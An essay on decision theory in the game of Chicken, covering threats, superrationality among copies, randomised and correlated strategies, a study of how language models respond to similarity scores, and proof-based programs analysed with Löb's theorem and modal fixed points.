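Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, argues in a passage quoted in *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. His example adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "Nuke", which gives both players −100. One player can threaten to use it unless the other cooperates, while planning to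 defect. Nobody would have a reason to threaten a rock this way, so Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should not be the kind that gives in.

Applied to Chicken, his principle supports refusing to swerve for a bot installed by an engineer who studies his opponent, because the engineer would not have installed it against an opponent who never swerves. It does not support refusing to swerve for a rock that is already on the accelerator. A driver who refuses in that case gets −10, and one who swerves gets −1.

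The post's author responds by imagining a player who does nuke rocks so that his other victims will go on believing that surrender is their best option. The player accepts that he will lose when he occasionally meets a rock. He has "transformed the game" into Hawk-Dove and become a rock that always plays hawk. This is a good objection to the idea that refusing always removes the threat, because the threatener is intelligent and made his commitment for gain, yet a single victim's refusal would not have stopped him.

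A comment in the discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests a test that applies whether or not the opponent is intelligent. UDT and functional decision theory swerve for a boulder by default if yielding to it has no connection to having boulders thrown at you. Another comment treats an agent that has permanently disabled itself to extract a payment as either a "minion" that something else sent or a natural feature of a hostile world. If it is a minion, the driver should ask whether its sender would have sent it to someone who refuses.

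She may have more influence on such senders than it seems if other drivers decide the same way she does. An engineer who installs a bot without studying anyone gets 1 from each driver who yields and −10 from each who refuses. He would get 0 by swerving, so the bot is worthwhile only if more than ten drivers in eleven yield. If more than one driver in eleven runs her decision procedure, and he knows how common each policy is, that procedure determines whether he installs the bot.

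## What should an agent do when the opponent is a copy of itself?

Suppose a driver meets her copy, and both know they share a decision procedure. If the procedure is deterministic, they either both swerve and get 0 or both go straight and get −10. She cannot get 1, because that would require her to go straight while her copy swerves. She should therefore swerve, since her only possible payoffs are 0 and −10.

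A driver who never swerves beats a perfect predictor, but she crashes against a copy of herself and gets the worst possible payoff. She may have adopted this policy because predictors yield to it, but her copy adopted it for the same reason and will not yield.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, made the same argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma and applied it to all ideal reasoners, not only copies. Two students in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Hofstadter thought that if reason determines what to do in a symmetric game, it must likewise give every player the same answer. Each player then only has to compare the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) formalizes this as the *Hofstadter equilibrium*, the outcome with the highest payoff among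 those in which all players make the same move. In Chicken, this is mutual swerving.

Hofstadter's version requires each player to be rational, to expect the others to be rational, to expect them to expect it, and so on. He tested it by asking twenty friends to play a Prisoner's Dilemma by post, with each friend choosing a single move to play against all nineteen others. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each, some of them for reasons unrelated to his argument. His friends were bright, and he had told them the others were too, but they were not copies of one another. Two programs with the same code don't need a shared ideal of reason, because their moves will match even if the code is badly designed.

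### What do two causal theorists do?

A causal decision theorist would object that her copy is in another car and that nothing she does can affect its move. If the copy is going to swerve, she will get 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected, told Hofstadter, "I might as well consider that everything else is already fixed."

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that thought is enough to decide her move. In Chicken, she also has to judge whether her copy's chance of going straight is above or below one in ten, and her best evidence is her own reasoning. If she concludes that they will both swerve, she should go straight. But her copy will have reasoned the same way and decided to go straight too, so she should swerve after all, and neither move is stable.

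The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a theory of this kind of deliberation, which Pacuit presents in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*. If an agent calculates her expected payoffs and learns something from the calculation that bears on them, she should recalculate using that information.

Two causal theorists who know that they think alike might each begin with a 50% estimate that the other will go straight. Swerving then has an expected payoff of −0.5 and going straight −4.5, so both lean towards swerving. Each knows that the other has made the same calculation, so she lowers her estimate. Once it drops below 10%, going straight has the higher expected payoff and the estimate starts to rise. If they adjust in small steps, they settle at 10%. If each then goes straight with 10% probability, they are in the mixed equilibrium and get −0.1 each on average.

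If two causal theorists revise their estimates in large steps, the estimates can swing back and forth without settling, and the result depends on when they stop thinking. Two who calculate only once may do better or much worse. If each starts with a 50% estimate that the other will go straight, both swerve and get 0, but if each starts at 5%, both go straight and get −10.

Causal reasoning can therefore lead to only a small loss in Chicken. Careful causal theorists get 0.1 less than copies who swerve, and the difference would be even smaller if the crash were worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would lose the whole benefit of cooperating.

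In reply to Nagel, Hofstadter imagined the other players' answers on the table in sealed envelopes. A player who has written 49 as the answer to the division checks her work and changes it to 39. The answers in the envelopes don't change, but her beliefs about them do. A causal theorist can accept this and still deny that it gives the player a reason to act, since changing her beliefs doesn't change the answers. Under evidential decision theory, the evidence is reason enough. Under functional decision theory, the driver's move and her copy's move are outputs of one computation, so it makes sense for her to choose as if she were choosing both. This reasoning relies on a counterpossible, as did the argument for refusing the engineer's bot.

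Another of Hofstadter's examples fits Chicken better than it fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. You and your friend Jane have the same taste in music, and there are two good concerts on the same evening. You would like to go to the better one and have Jane tell you about the other, which would be almost as good as going. But Jane will want to go to the better one too. Similarly, a driver who goes straight in the hope that her copy will swerve is relying on a difference between them, but she can predict her copy only because they decide in the same way.

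*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* reports an objection from the game theorist Ken Binmore. If players may consider only the outcomes in which they all do the same thing, they are in effect making a collective decision and no longer playing a game. This is a good objection to Hofstadter's claim about rational people in general, who are free to differ. It is weaker against copies, because their moves actually match, rather than matching only because a theorist has ruled out the other outcomes.

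### Should copies ever randomise?

*Superrational types* (2018) gives an example of a game in which both players would do better by making different moves than in the superrational outcome, where they make the same move. Chicken has no such outcome, since a driver who swerves alone gets less than she would if both swerved. But if the driver who goes straight gains much more than the one who swerves loses, both could do better on average by sometimes making different moves.

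Copies can do this if their procedure ends with the roll of a die. They then have the same probability of going straight but can end up making different moves. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* calls the best shared probability the *co-action equilibrium*. If each copy independently goes straight with probability q, each has an expected payoff of:

(1 − q)²R + q(1 − q)(T + S) + q²P

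Both drivers swerve with probability (1 − q)² and crash with probability q². Each driver wins with probability q(1 − q) and loses with the same probability.

With the main payoffs, R and T + S are both 0, so the formula reduces to −10q². The payoffs from winning and losing cancel out, so only crashes affect the expected payoff. The best q is therefore 0, and the copies should always swerve.

The result is different if T = 5, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −100. The expected payoff is then 4q − 104q², which is highest at q = 1/52, so each copy should go straight about 2% of the time. Each copy's average payoff is then 1/26, or about 0.04, slightly better than the 0 it would get if both always swerved, even though a crash is ten times worse than before.

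Randomising helps copies only if T + S is greater than 2R, meaning that the two drivers get more in total when one wins and the other loses than when both swerve. The crash payoff P doesn't affect this condition because a crash is extremely unlikely when q, the probability of driving straight, is very small. If the condition holds, the best q is (T + S − 2R) / (2(T + S − R − P)), which approaches one half as T grows without limit.

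In the mixed Nash equilibrium with the second set of payoffs, each driver goes straight with probability 5/104, or about 4.8%, and gets −0.05 on average. For any Chicken payoffs, the best probability of going straight for copies is less than half the Nash probability. A copy takes into account that her opponent will go straight more often if she does, while a player in the Nash equilibrium treats her opponent's probability as given.

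#### Sticking to the die

A driver may be tempted to ignore the result of her die roll. Hofstadter discusses this problem in his "Platonia dilemma", in which a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who cannot communicate. Anyone may claim the money by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one person replies. Superrational players each roll a die and reply with probability 1/20, which gives each of them nearly a 2% chance of the prize. People often object that a player who rolls "don't reply" has nothing to lose by replying anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who would do this never decided to follow the die.

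With the second set of payoffs in Chicken, a driver is tempted to go straight when her die comes up "swerve". The other driver's die will almost certainly have come up the same, so going straight seems to be worth 2.98 on average and swerving −0.02. But her copy faces the same temptation, and if both give in, they each get −100. A causal theorist would see no reason to resist, so two causal theorists can't sustain a 1/52 probability of going straight.

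The copies' random choices must also be independent. Computers often calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. Copies with the same seed would get the same numbers, so they would crash every time they went straight.

#### A dispute over timeless decision theory

In an online debate in 2010, a sceptic asked what timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, would recommend in Chicken. Both theories treat copies the same way. A defender answered, using the main payoffs, that the agent swerves if both players know they share a decision procedure, and otherwise does what a causal theorist would do.

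The sceptic was more interested in a version in which winning is worth 2 and losing is still worth −1. He claimed that Chicken could have a mixed Nash equilibrium that was better than mutual swerving, so causal decision theorists would outperform timeless ones.

This cannot happen in any game of Chicken. A driver's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium equals her payoff from swerving, (1 − q)R + qS, which is less than R because S is less than R. If a crash is worth −10 in the sceptic's version, each driver goes straight with probability 2/11 and expects about −0.18, compared with 0 if both swerve.

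He was right that copies can do better than always swerving with those payoffs. If each independently goes straight with probability 1/22, they average about 0.02 each. But either driver alone would gain by going straight more often, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium and does not favour causal theorists. If the copies could use a shared coin to decide who goes straight, they would average 0.5 each.

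### Telling two copies apart

A shared coin is better than separate dice because it rules out crashes. One driver goes straight on heads and the other on tails, so each gets (T + S)/2 on average. With the second set of payoffs, this average is 2, which is 52 times what the copies get from rolling separate dice. With the main payoffs it is 0, the same as always swerving. A shared coin, like separate dice, improves on mutual swerving only when T + S is greater than 2R.

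The coin works like a traffic light, since neither driver gains by disobeying it while the other obeys. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The drivers don't need to be copies or believe in superrationality, so two causal decision theorists could use the coin just as well.

But when T + S is less than 2R, copies can get more than selfish players could from any signal they would obey. In a standard textbook example, T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. The best correlated equilibrium gives each player 5.25 on average, while copies who swerve get 6 each.

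#### Finding a difference

Copies may not have a coin to flip. One participant in the 2010 debate suggested using the digits of pi instead, which look random and are available to everybody. Another asked how players who cannot communicate would agree on which digit to use. Exact copies would pick the same digit, but they would also respond to it in the same way unless they had a rule such as "if the digit is odd, the northbound car goes straight" and knew which of them was driving north.

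The copies can coordinate using any reliable difference between their situations, even one unrelated to the payoffs. If the game assigns each driver a number, the shared procedure can be "go straight if you are player 0 and swerve if you are player 1". The drivers then have different information, so they are no longer copies in the strict sense, but they still run the same code. If the numbers are random, each driver's expected payoff is 2 before she learns her number. Player 1 may be disappointed to learn hers, but swerving is still her best reply.

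Messages are useless on their own, because copies in identical situations send identical messages. They become useful if each copy has a private source of randomness. Each could flip a coin ten times and send the results to the other as a binary number. The copy with the higher number goes straight. There is a one in 1,024 chance of a tie, in which case they flip again.

Programmers have proposed bots that do something similar in a game close to Chicken. Two players compete for three cookies. If they choose different moves, the one who chose the greedy move gets two cookies and the other gets one. If they choose the same move, neither gets any. The game differs from Chicken because players do as badly when both give way as when both hold firm.

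One proposal is a family of bots with two versions, 0 and 1. Each player flips a coin to decide which version to submit. Against any bot outside the family, the bot makes the greedy move. Against another member, it adds the two version numbers and its own player number, which is also 0 or 1, and makes the greedy move if the total is odd. The players' totals always differ by one, so exactly one is odd. Neither player can rig the result, because both outcomes are equally likely as long as one player's coin is fair. But the game has to supply the player numbers, because two copies without them would calculate the same total.

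Another bot uses *hashes*. A hash is a number calculated from a piece of text, and a small change to the text usually gives a completely different number. The bot calculates a hash of its own code and one of its opponent's. If the sum of the two hashes is odd, the bot with the higher hash makes the greedy move, and if it is even, the one with the lower hash does. Each bot also contains a random comment, a line of text that doesn't affect what the program does, so that two otherwise identical bots will have different hashes.

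According to the proposal, this bot averages 1.5 cookies against another of its kind and also against a perfect predictor. Against a bot that always makes the greedy move, it averages 0.5 because it gives way only half the time. Always giving way would earn it 1, so the loss is modest in the cookie game. In Chicken, it would crash into half of the opponents that never swerve, for an average payoff of −5.5 with the main payoffs and −50.5 with the second set. A driver would be foolish to use it without first checking that her opponent follows the same rule.

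Opponents with slightly different rules are dangerous too. Suppose one bot compares hashes as described and the other uses them to look up a digit of pi. Each has an even chance of going straight, and if their choices are independent, a quarter of their meetings will end in a crash. With the second set of payoffs, each would average −24, much worse than if both always swerved.

### How alike must near-copies be?

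Programs that swerve only when the opponent's code matches their own character for character can form an equilibrium. But this test rejects an opponent that behaves identically if its code has an extra space or is written in another language. Checking for identical behaviour would be better, but Rice's theorem implies that no program can do this correctly for every pair of programs.

The sceptic in the 2010 debate also asked whether two timeless agents would stop treating each other as copies if their payoffs differed by a tiny amount. The defender thought the agents should ignore any difference too small to affect what a causal theorist would do. The sceptic had some reason to find this bizarre, since causal theorists don't treat copies as special.

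*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) treats being a copy as a matter of degree. If one player switches strategies, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise doesn't switch. In a *similarity equilibrium*, neither player wants to switch, given that the other may switch too. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and adopt whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff.

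Suppose two drivers plan to swerve, and one considers going straight. Let b be the probability that the other driver goes straight given that she does. With the main payoffs, she can expect b × (−10) + (1 − b) × 1, or 1 − 11b, from going straight. If b is more than 1/11, this is less than the 0 she gets when both swerve, so a fairly weak resemblance between the drivers is enough to deter her from going straight outright.

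She might still consider going straight occasionally. Once we allow that, their definition gives an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability (1 − b) / (10(1 + b)):

| Similarity (b) | Chance that each driver goes straight | Each driver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | 6% | −0.036 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | −0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | −0.0003 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

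Near-copies thus do almost as well as exact copies. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any symmetric two-player game, a player's payoff in a similarity equilibrium falls short of the payoff from the best shared strategy by at most (1 − b) times the full range of payoffs. This bound is very loose in Chicken. At a similarity of 0.95, it allows a loss of 0.55, but the actual loss is less than 0.0001.

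The value of b is harder to know. It depends on whether the other driver would change his mind along with her, and past agreement is only indirect evidence of that. Two drivers who agreed on 95% of their past decisions may still differ on this one.

Kundu and colleagues also tested how nine large language models respond to being told how similar they are to the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. In Chicken, changes in the score mattered mostly at the low end. This roughly matches the formula, because a driver in Chicken needs much less similarity to rule out going straight entirely.

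The other results are a reason not to assume that copies will reason like superrational players. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and in the examples that the researchers read, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100%. An agent that follows causal decision theory can still do so when it plays against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

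Some models also cooperated in response to scores that were only random noise. In Chicken, a driver could exploit this by faking a high score and going straight, which would give him a payoff of 1 if the other driver swerved because she believed they were alike. She would have no better reply to his going straight, but he might not have risked it without the fake score.

### What if the opponent may be a copy or a responder?

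When the models' reasoning treated the score as the chance that both players would make the same move, it also had to include a guess about what the other player would do otherwise. The guess was usually that he would act as an independent rational player, but for a few models it was that he would do the opposite. In Chicken, someone who always does the opposite is a perfect responder, so this second guess raises a practical problem for a driver who knows that her opponent is either her copy or a perfect responder but cannot tell which.

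Let c be the probability that he is a copy. If she never swerves, she gets −10 against a copy and 1 against a responder. If she always swerves, she gets 0 against a copy and −1 against a responder. Her expected payoffs are:

- from never swerving, c × (−10) + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − 11c
- from always swerving, c × 0 + (1 − c) × (−1) = c − 1

Never swerving is better only if c is less than 1/6. This matches the 5/6 threshold for Brams and Kilgour's predictor, who makes the same move as the other driver when he is wrong, just as a copy would. With general payoffs, never swerving is better if c is less than (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). With the second set of payoffs, this threshold is only about 5.7%.

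When the chance of facing a copy is exactly 1/6, both policies have an expected payoff of −0.83. A driver can do much better by using a private die to decide whether to go straight. Suppose the responder knows her probability of going straight but cannot foresee the roll. He will swerve whenever that probability is above 1/10. If she goes straight a quarter of the time, she averages 0.25 against him and −0.625 against a copy who does the same. Since the responder is five times as likely as the copy, her overall average is about 0.10.

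If the responder can also foresee the roll, he goes straight every time she is going to swerve. Her best policy is then to go straight half the time, which gives her an average payoff of −0.42. This is still better than either fixed policy, and never swerving becomes her best choice only if the chance of meeting a copy is 1/11 or less.

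## What happens when each player decides by proving facts about the other's program?

If both drivers are programs that can read each other's code, neither has to guess what kind of opponent it faces. Each can search for a proof of what the other will do, which avoids the infinite regress that would result if they simulated each other.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how such programs play that game. Their simplest one, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tried to predict this result without hints,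 and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. Similar rules in Chicken give results that are just as hard to guess, including a crash.

### Two ways to write a responder

A responder should swerve exactly when its opponent goes straight. No program can follow that rule against every opponent, because against a copy it would have to swerve exactly when it goes straight. It can only act on what it manages to prove, and it needs a default move for when it finds no proof. There are two natural versions:

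- Program *A* swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve.
- Program *B* goes straight unless it can prove that its opponent will go straight.

Suppose for now that both programs can search all proofs, however long. Against a program that never swerves, *B* finds a proof that its opponent will go straight, so it swerves. *A* looks for a proof that its opponent will swerve, finds none, and swerves by default. Against a program that always swerves, *A* finds its proof and goes straight, while *B* finds no proof that its opponent will go straight, so it goes straight by default. *A* and *B* therefore behave identically against fixed bots.

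### What arithmetic cannot prove about itself

The proofs start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of basic facts about whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs and proofs because both are text, and text can be coded as numbers. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, a computer can check whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another, and even a fairly weak theory of arithmetic can represent any relation that a computer can check. A sentence of arithmetic can therefore mean "there is a proof that *A* swerves".

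Kurt Gödel used this in 1931 to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof". If it had a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have led to a falsehood. Assuming they don't, the sentence has no proof and is therefore true.

Gödel's second result is that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which means that its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. If PA could prove that even one sentence has no proof in PA, it would therefore prove its own consistency. So PA can never prove that an unlimited search for a proof in PA will fail.

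Martin Löb proved in 1955 that PA can prove a claim of the form "if S has a proof in PA, then S is true" only if PA can also prove the sentence S itself. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, which is unsolved. If PA could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof in PA, then it is true", then PA could prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

Löb's theorem is useful for programs that act on proofs because it implies that PA can prove a prediction whenever PA can prove that the prediction would come true if it were provable in PA.

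### How the two responders fare

Against its copy, *A* swerves if and only if there is no proof that the copy swerves. The copy makes the same move as *A*, so the sentence "*A* swerves against its copy" is true if and only if it has no proof. This is a Gödel sentence, which is true but unprovable, so both programs swerve and get 0, although neither can prove that the other will swerve.

The sentence "*B* goes straight against its copy" is also a Gödel sentence, for the same reason. Each *B* searches for a proof that the other will go straight. No such proof exists, even though the statement is true, so both go straight and get −10. More time would not help, because the search is already unlimited.

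When *A* meets *B*, *A* searches for a proof that *B* will swerve, and *B* searches for a proof that *A* will go straight. Both find their proofs, so *A* goes straight and gets 1, while *B* swerves and gets −1. If PA proved that *A* goes straight and *B* swerves, both programs would find the proof and do exactly that. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that *A* goes straight and *B* swerves. This rules out the other result that seemed possible, in which neither program finds a proof, *A* swerves and *B* goes straight.

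Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the proof of Löb's theorem for two cooperative programs. Their steps also work for *A* and *B*:

1. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then *A* goes straight and *B* swerves".
2. Suppose L has a proof. PA can then prove that L has a proof, because checking one is just a calculation. Together with L, this gives a proof that *A* goes straight and *B* swerves.
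3. Both programs find this proof, so *A* does go straight and *B* does swerve.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L has a proof, then *A* goes straight and *B* swerves. This is what L claims, so we have proved L. It follows that *A* goes straight and *B* swerves.

### Working out the moves level by level

We can find these results mechanically, without a new argument for each pair of programs. Barasz and colleagues show that when two programs of this type play each other, their moves depend only on what each tries to prove and what it does if it succeeds, not on the programming language. These rules always determine a single result.

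To find each program's move, we use a series of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "provable" means "true at every lower level". Level 0 has nothing below it, so everything counts as provable there, including contradictions. It represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot disprove. We work out each program's move at each level, starting from level 0, and the program actually makes the move that eventually stays the same at all higher levels.

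*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that the moves always eventually stop changing as the levels rise. A claim that something is provable can change from true to false at a higher level, but never back. Each program relies on a fixed number of such claims, so its move can change only a limited number of times.

In the table, each cell gives the first program's move and then the second's.

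| Meeting | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and never-swerver | straight, straight | swerve, straight | swerve, straight | −1, 1 |
| *A* and always-swerver | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | 1, −1 |
| *B* and never-swerver | swerve, straight | swerve, straight | swerve, straight | −1, 1 |
| *B* and always-swerver | swerve, swerve | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | 1, −1 |
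| *A* and its copy | straight, straight | swerve, swerve | swerve, swerve | 0, 0 |
| *B* and its copy | swerve, swerve | straight, straight | straight, straight | −10, −10 |
| *A* and *B* | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | 1, −1 |

When *A* plays its copy, each counts at level 0 as having proved that the other swerves, so both go straight. Because "the other swerves" is false at level 0, it is not provable at any later level. Both therefore swerve from level 1 onward.

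### Reasoning from a stronger theory

*A* cannot prove that its copy will swerve because it cannot prove that PA is consistent. Most people who use PA believe that PA is consistent, so a programmer might add this as an axiom to get a stronger theory, PA+1. Let *A+* be the program that follows the same rule as *A* but searches for proofs in PA+1.

In the level method, the new axiom lets *A+* ignore level 0, the only level where PA is inconsistent. So at each level, *A+* goes straight if its opponent swerves at every lower level except level 0.

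| Meeting | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A+* and *A* | straight, straight | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | 1, −1 |
| *A+* and its copy | straight, straight | straight, straight | swerve, swerve | 0, 0 |
| *A+* and never-swerver | straight, straight | straight, straight | swerve, straight | −1, 1 |
| *A+* and *B* | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | 1, −1 |

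*A+* beats *A* and is no worse off in the other meetings. It can prove that *A* will swerve because *A* would go straight only if PA proved that *A+* swerves. *A+* swerves only when its own search fails, so PA would have proved that a sentence has no proof in PA+1. This would imply that PA+1 is consistent, and therefore that PA is too. But PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The new axiom rules that out, so *A* must swerve.

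Barasz and colleagues needed the same extra axiom in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An opponent like FairBot defects against that program because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in PA+1.

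PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. A commenter on the forum post *Modal Chicken* claimed that when two programs like *A* use different theories from this series, "the stronger proof system wins", but then doubted the proof. It assumes that the stronger theory has an axiom that everything the weaker one proves is true, while the theories in the post include only the axiom that the weaker one is consistent. The level method still confirms the claim. The program with the weaker theory swerves and the one with the stronger theory goes straight. If both programs use the same theory, both swerve.

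The commenter also worked out that programs like *B* behave in the opposite way. When two of them use different theories, the stronger reasoner proves that the weaker one will go straight, so it swerves. The weaker one proves nothing about its opponent, so it goes straight and wins. Brams's paradox of omniscience thus applies to *B* but not to *A*, which gains by being the better predictor.

If everyone submits some version of *A*, each player wants the strongest theory, and choosing a program becomes a contest to name the biggest number. Barasz and colleagues left games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma as an open problem. They expected that the natural versions of their programs would turn such games into bargaining problems but would not show how to resolve them.

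The contest is useful because it never leads to a crash. Suppose two drivers each pick a whole number from 0 to 1,023 at random and submit a version of *A* with that many extra axioms. The driver with the higher number wins, and in a tie both swerve. The drivers have in effect shared a coin without communicating. If the winner gets 5 and the loser gets −1, each averages almost 2. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* proves more generally that players who independently randomize which program they submit can achieve any mixture of outcomes that they could have achieved with a shared coin. But a driver who cares only about her own payoff would choose 1,023 instead of picking at random.

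The same post shows that for any finite set of these programs, a stronger program can beat them all at matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The stronger program waits for a level at which its opponents' moves have settled, then plays the winning reply. One reader thought researchers were right to be moving from this approach towards *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

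### Checking the results in *Modal Chicken*

*Modal Chicken* was its author's first attempt at this kind of mathematics, and it ends with the author wondering whether "everything I have just written is nonsense", though not all of it is. The post begins with two fixed bots: SwerveBot, which always swerves, and NerveBot, which never does. It then introduces CarefulBot, which is meant to swerve if and only if its opponent doesn't. In practice, CarefulBot swerves only if it can prove that its opponent won't, which makes it the same as *B*.

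The post correctly states that CarefulBot goes straight against SwerveBot and swerves against NerveBot. It also claims to prove that CarefulBot swerves against a copy of itself, but this is false. To swerve, CarefulBot would have to find a proof that its copy goes straight. The copy would also swerve, so PA would have proved something false. As a commenter pointed out, the post wrongly assumes that a true statement about CarefulBot's move must have a proof.

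Other readers suggested renaming the program BoldBot and using "CarefulBot" for a program that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. This second program is *A*, and it does what the author had hoped the original CarefulBot would do.

The author's own attempt at an improvement is AstuteBot, which imitates the reasoning of someone who beats a predictor. It asks whether its opponent could prove that AstuteBot will go straight, and whether the opponent would then swerve. If AstuteBot can prove in PA+2 that both are true, it goes straight, and otherwise it swerves. According to the post:

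- AstuteBot swerves against its copy and against NerveBot
- AstuteBot goes straight against SwerveBot and CarefulBot
- CarefulBot swerves against AstuteBot

A commenter objected that the post's plain description of AstuteBot differs in meaning from its technical version, but the level method gives the results above on either reading. AstuteBot goes straight at levels 0, 1 and 2 against NerveBot or a copy of itself, and swerves from level 3 onwards. It goes straight at every level against SwerveBot and CarefulBot.

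However, AstuteBot is more complicated than it needs to be. *A* gets the same results against SwerveBot, NerveBot, CarefulBot and its own copy while searching for only one proof in ordinary PA. The author compares CarefulBot's defeat by AstuteBot to a predictor's defeat by an agent who knows she is being predicted. The comparison is good and applies equally to CarefulBot's defeat by *A*.

### The proof-based updateless agent

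In the 2019 argument over whether an updateless agent would crash into a "formerly smart madman", the agent's defender described its decision rule with a formula. For each possible move, the agent finds the highest payoff it can prove the move would guarantee, then makes the move whose proven payoff is highest.

In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least −1. Going straight guarantees 1 if the agent can prove "if I go straight, my opponent will swerve", and only −10 otherwise. The agent therefore goes straight if it can prove this.

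The two rules are equivalent, although *A* seems to demand more because it needs an unconditional proof that its opponent will swerve. Suppose the agent has proved "if I go straight, my opponent will swerve". It will then go straight, and it can prove that it will by citing the proof it just found. Together, these facts prove that its opponent will swerve. So the defender was right to summarise the agent as one that swerves unless its opponent provably will.

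cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, analyses a general version of this rule, in which an agent takes an action if it can prove that the action implies a good outcome. If the action is going straight and the good outcome is that the opponent swerves, the post's four examples describe four opponents in Chicken:

| How the opponent decides | What the agent does | Agent's payoff |
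|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | Goes straight | 1 |
| Never swerves | Swerves | −1 |
| Always does the opposite of the agent | Goes straight | 1 |
| Always does the same as the agent | Swerves | 0 |

The 2019 formula has no rule for breaking ties, and a tie arises if the agent can prove that it will go straight. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the agent can also prove "if I swerve, I will get 1". Both moves then appear to guarantee the highest payoff in the game.

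An agent that breaks the tie by going straight behaves exactly like *A*, while one that breaks it by swerving loses to *B*. Any proof that this second agent will go straight would make it swerve, so no such proof can exist. *B* then has no reason to swerve and goes straight, so the agent swerves. Decision theorists sometimes add this kind of self-contradicting behaviour, coincidentally called the "chicken rule", on purpose to stop an agent from reasoning badly about moves it won't make.

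With the tie settled in favour of going straight, the agent is as vulnerable as *A*. It swerves for a never-swerver no matter who wrote it, even a madman who used to be smart. As the agent's defender acknowledged, it also swerves for a program that goes straight only against opponents who swerve for never-swervers. Such a program bases its move on how its opponent behaves, just as the engineer studied his opponent before deciding whether to install a bot.

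To exploit *A*, however, this program has to discover that *A* swerves against programs that never swerve. *A* swerves against them because its search for a proof fails, so the program can prove this in PA+1 but not in PA. If the program reasons only in PA and swerves when it finds no proof, both drivers swerve and get 0.

The same distinction explains why the agent's critic could expect to beat it by going straight. Although the agent may have far more computing power, she is in effect *A+* and the agent is *A*, because she assumes that PA is consistent and the agent lacks that axiom.

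An extra axiom does not make every agent predictable. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* gives counterexamples to a conjecture about when a stronger theory can predict another proof-based updateless agent. The counterexamples are decision problems other than Chicken.

### What changes when proofs have a length limit?

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch and colleagues study programs that look only for proofs of up to k characters and make a default move if they find none. One of them, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD defects if the limit is a billion characters but cooperates if the limit is ten, because no proof is that short.

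A program that runs out of time therefore plays its default move. With a limit of ten characters, *A* swerves against everyone, even an opponent that always swerves. *B* goes straight against everyone and crashes into opponents that never swerve. If a programmer is unsure how much computing time the program will have, *A* is much safer, because a mistake lowers *A*'s payoff by 1 but *B*'s by 9.

A limit makes no difference when either program meets its copy. If *A* found a proof that its copy swerves, both would go straight, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So *A* finds no such proof within any limit, and both programs swerve. Two *B*s always crash for the same reason.

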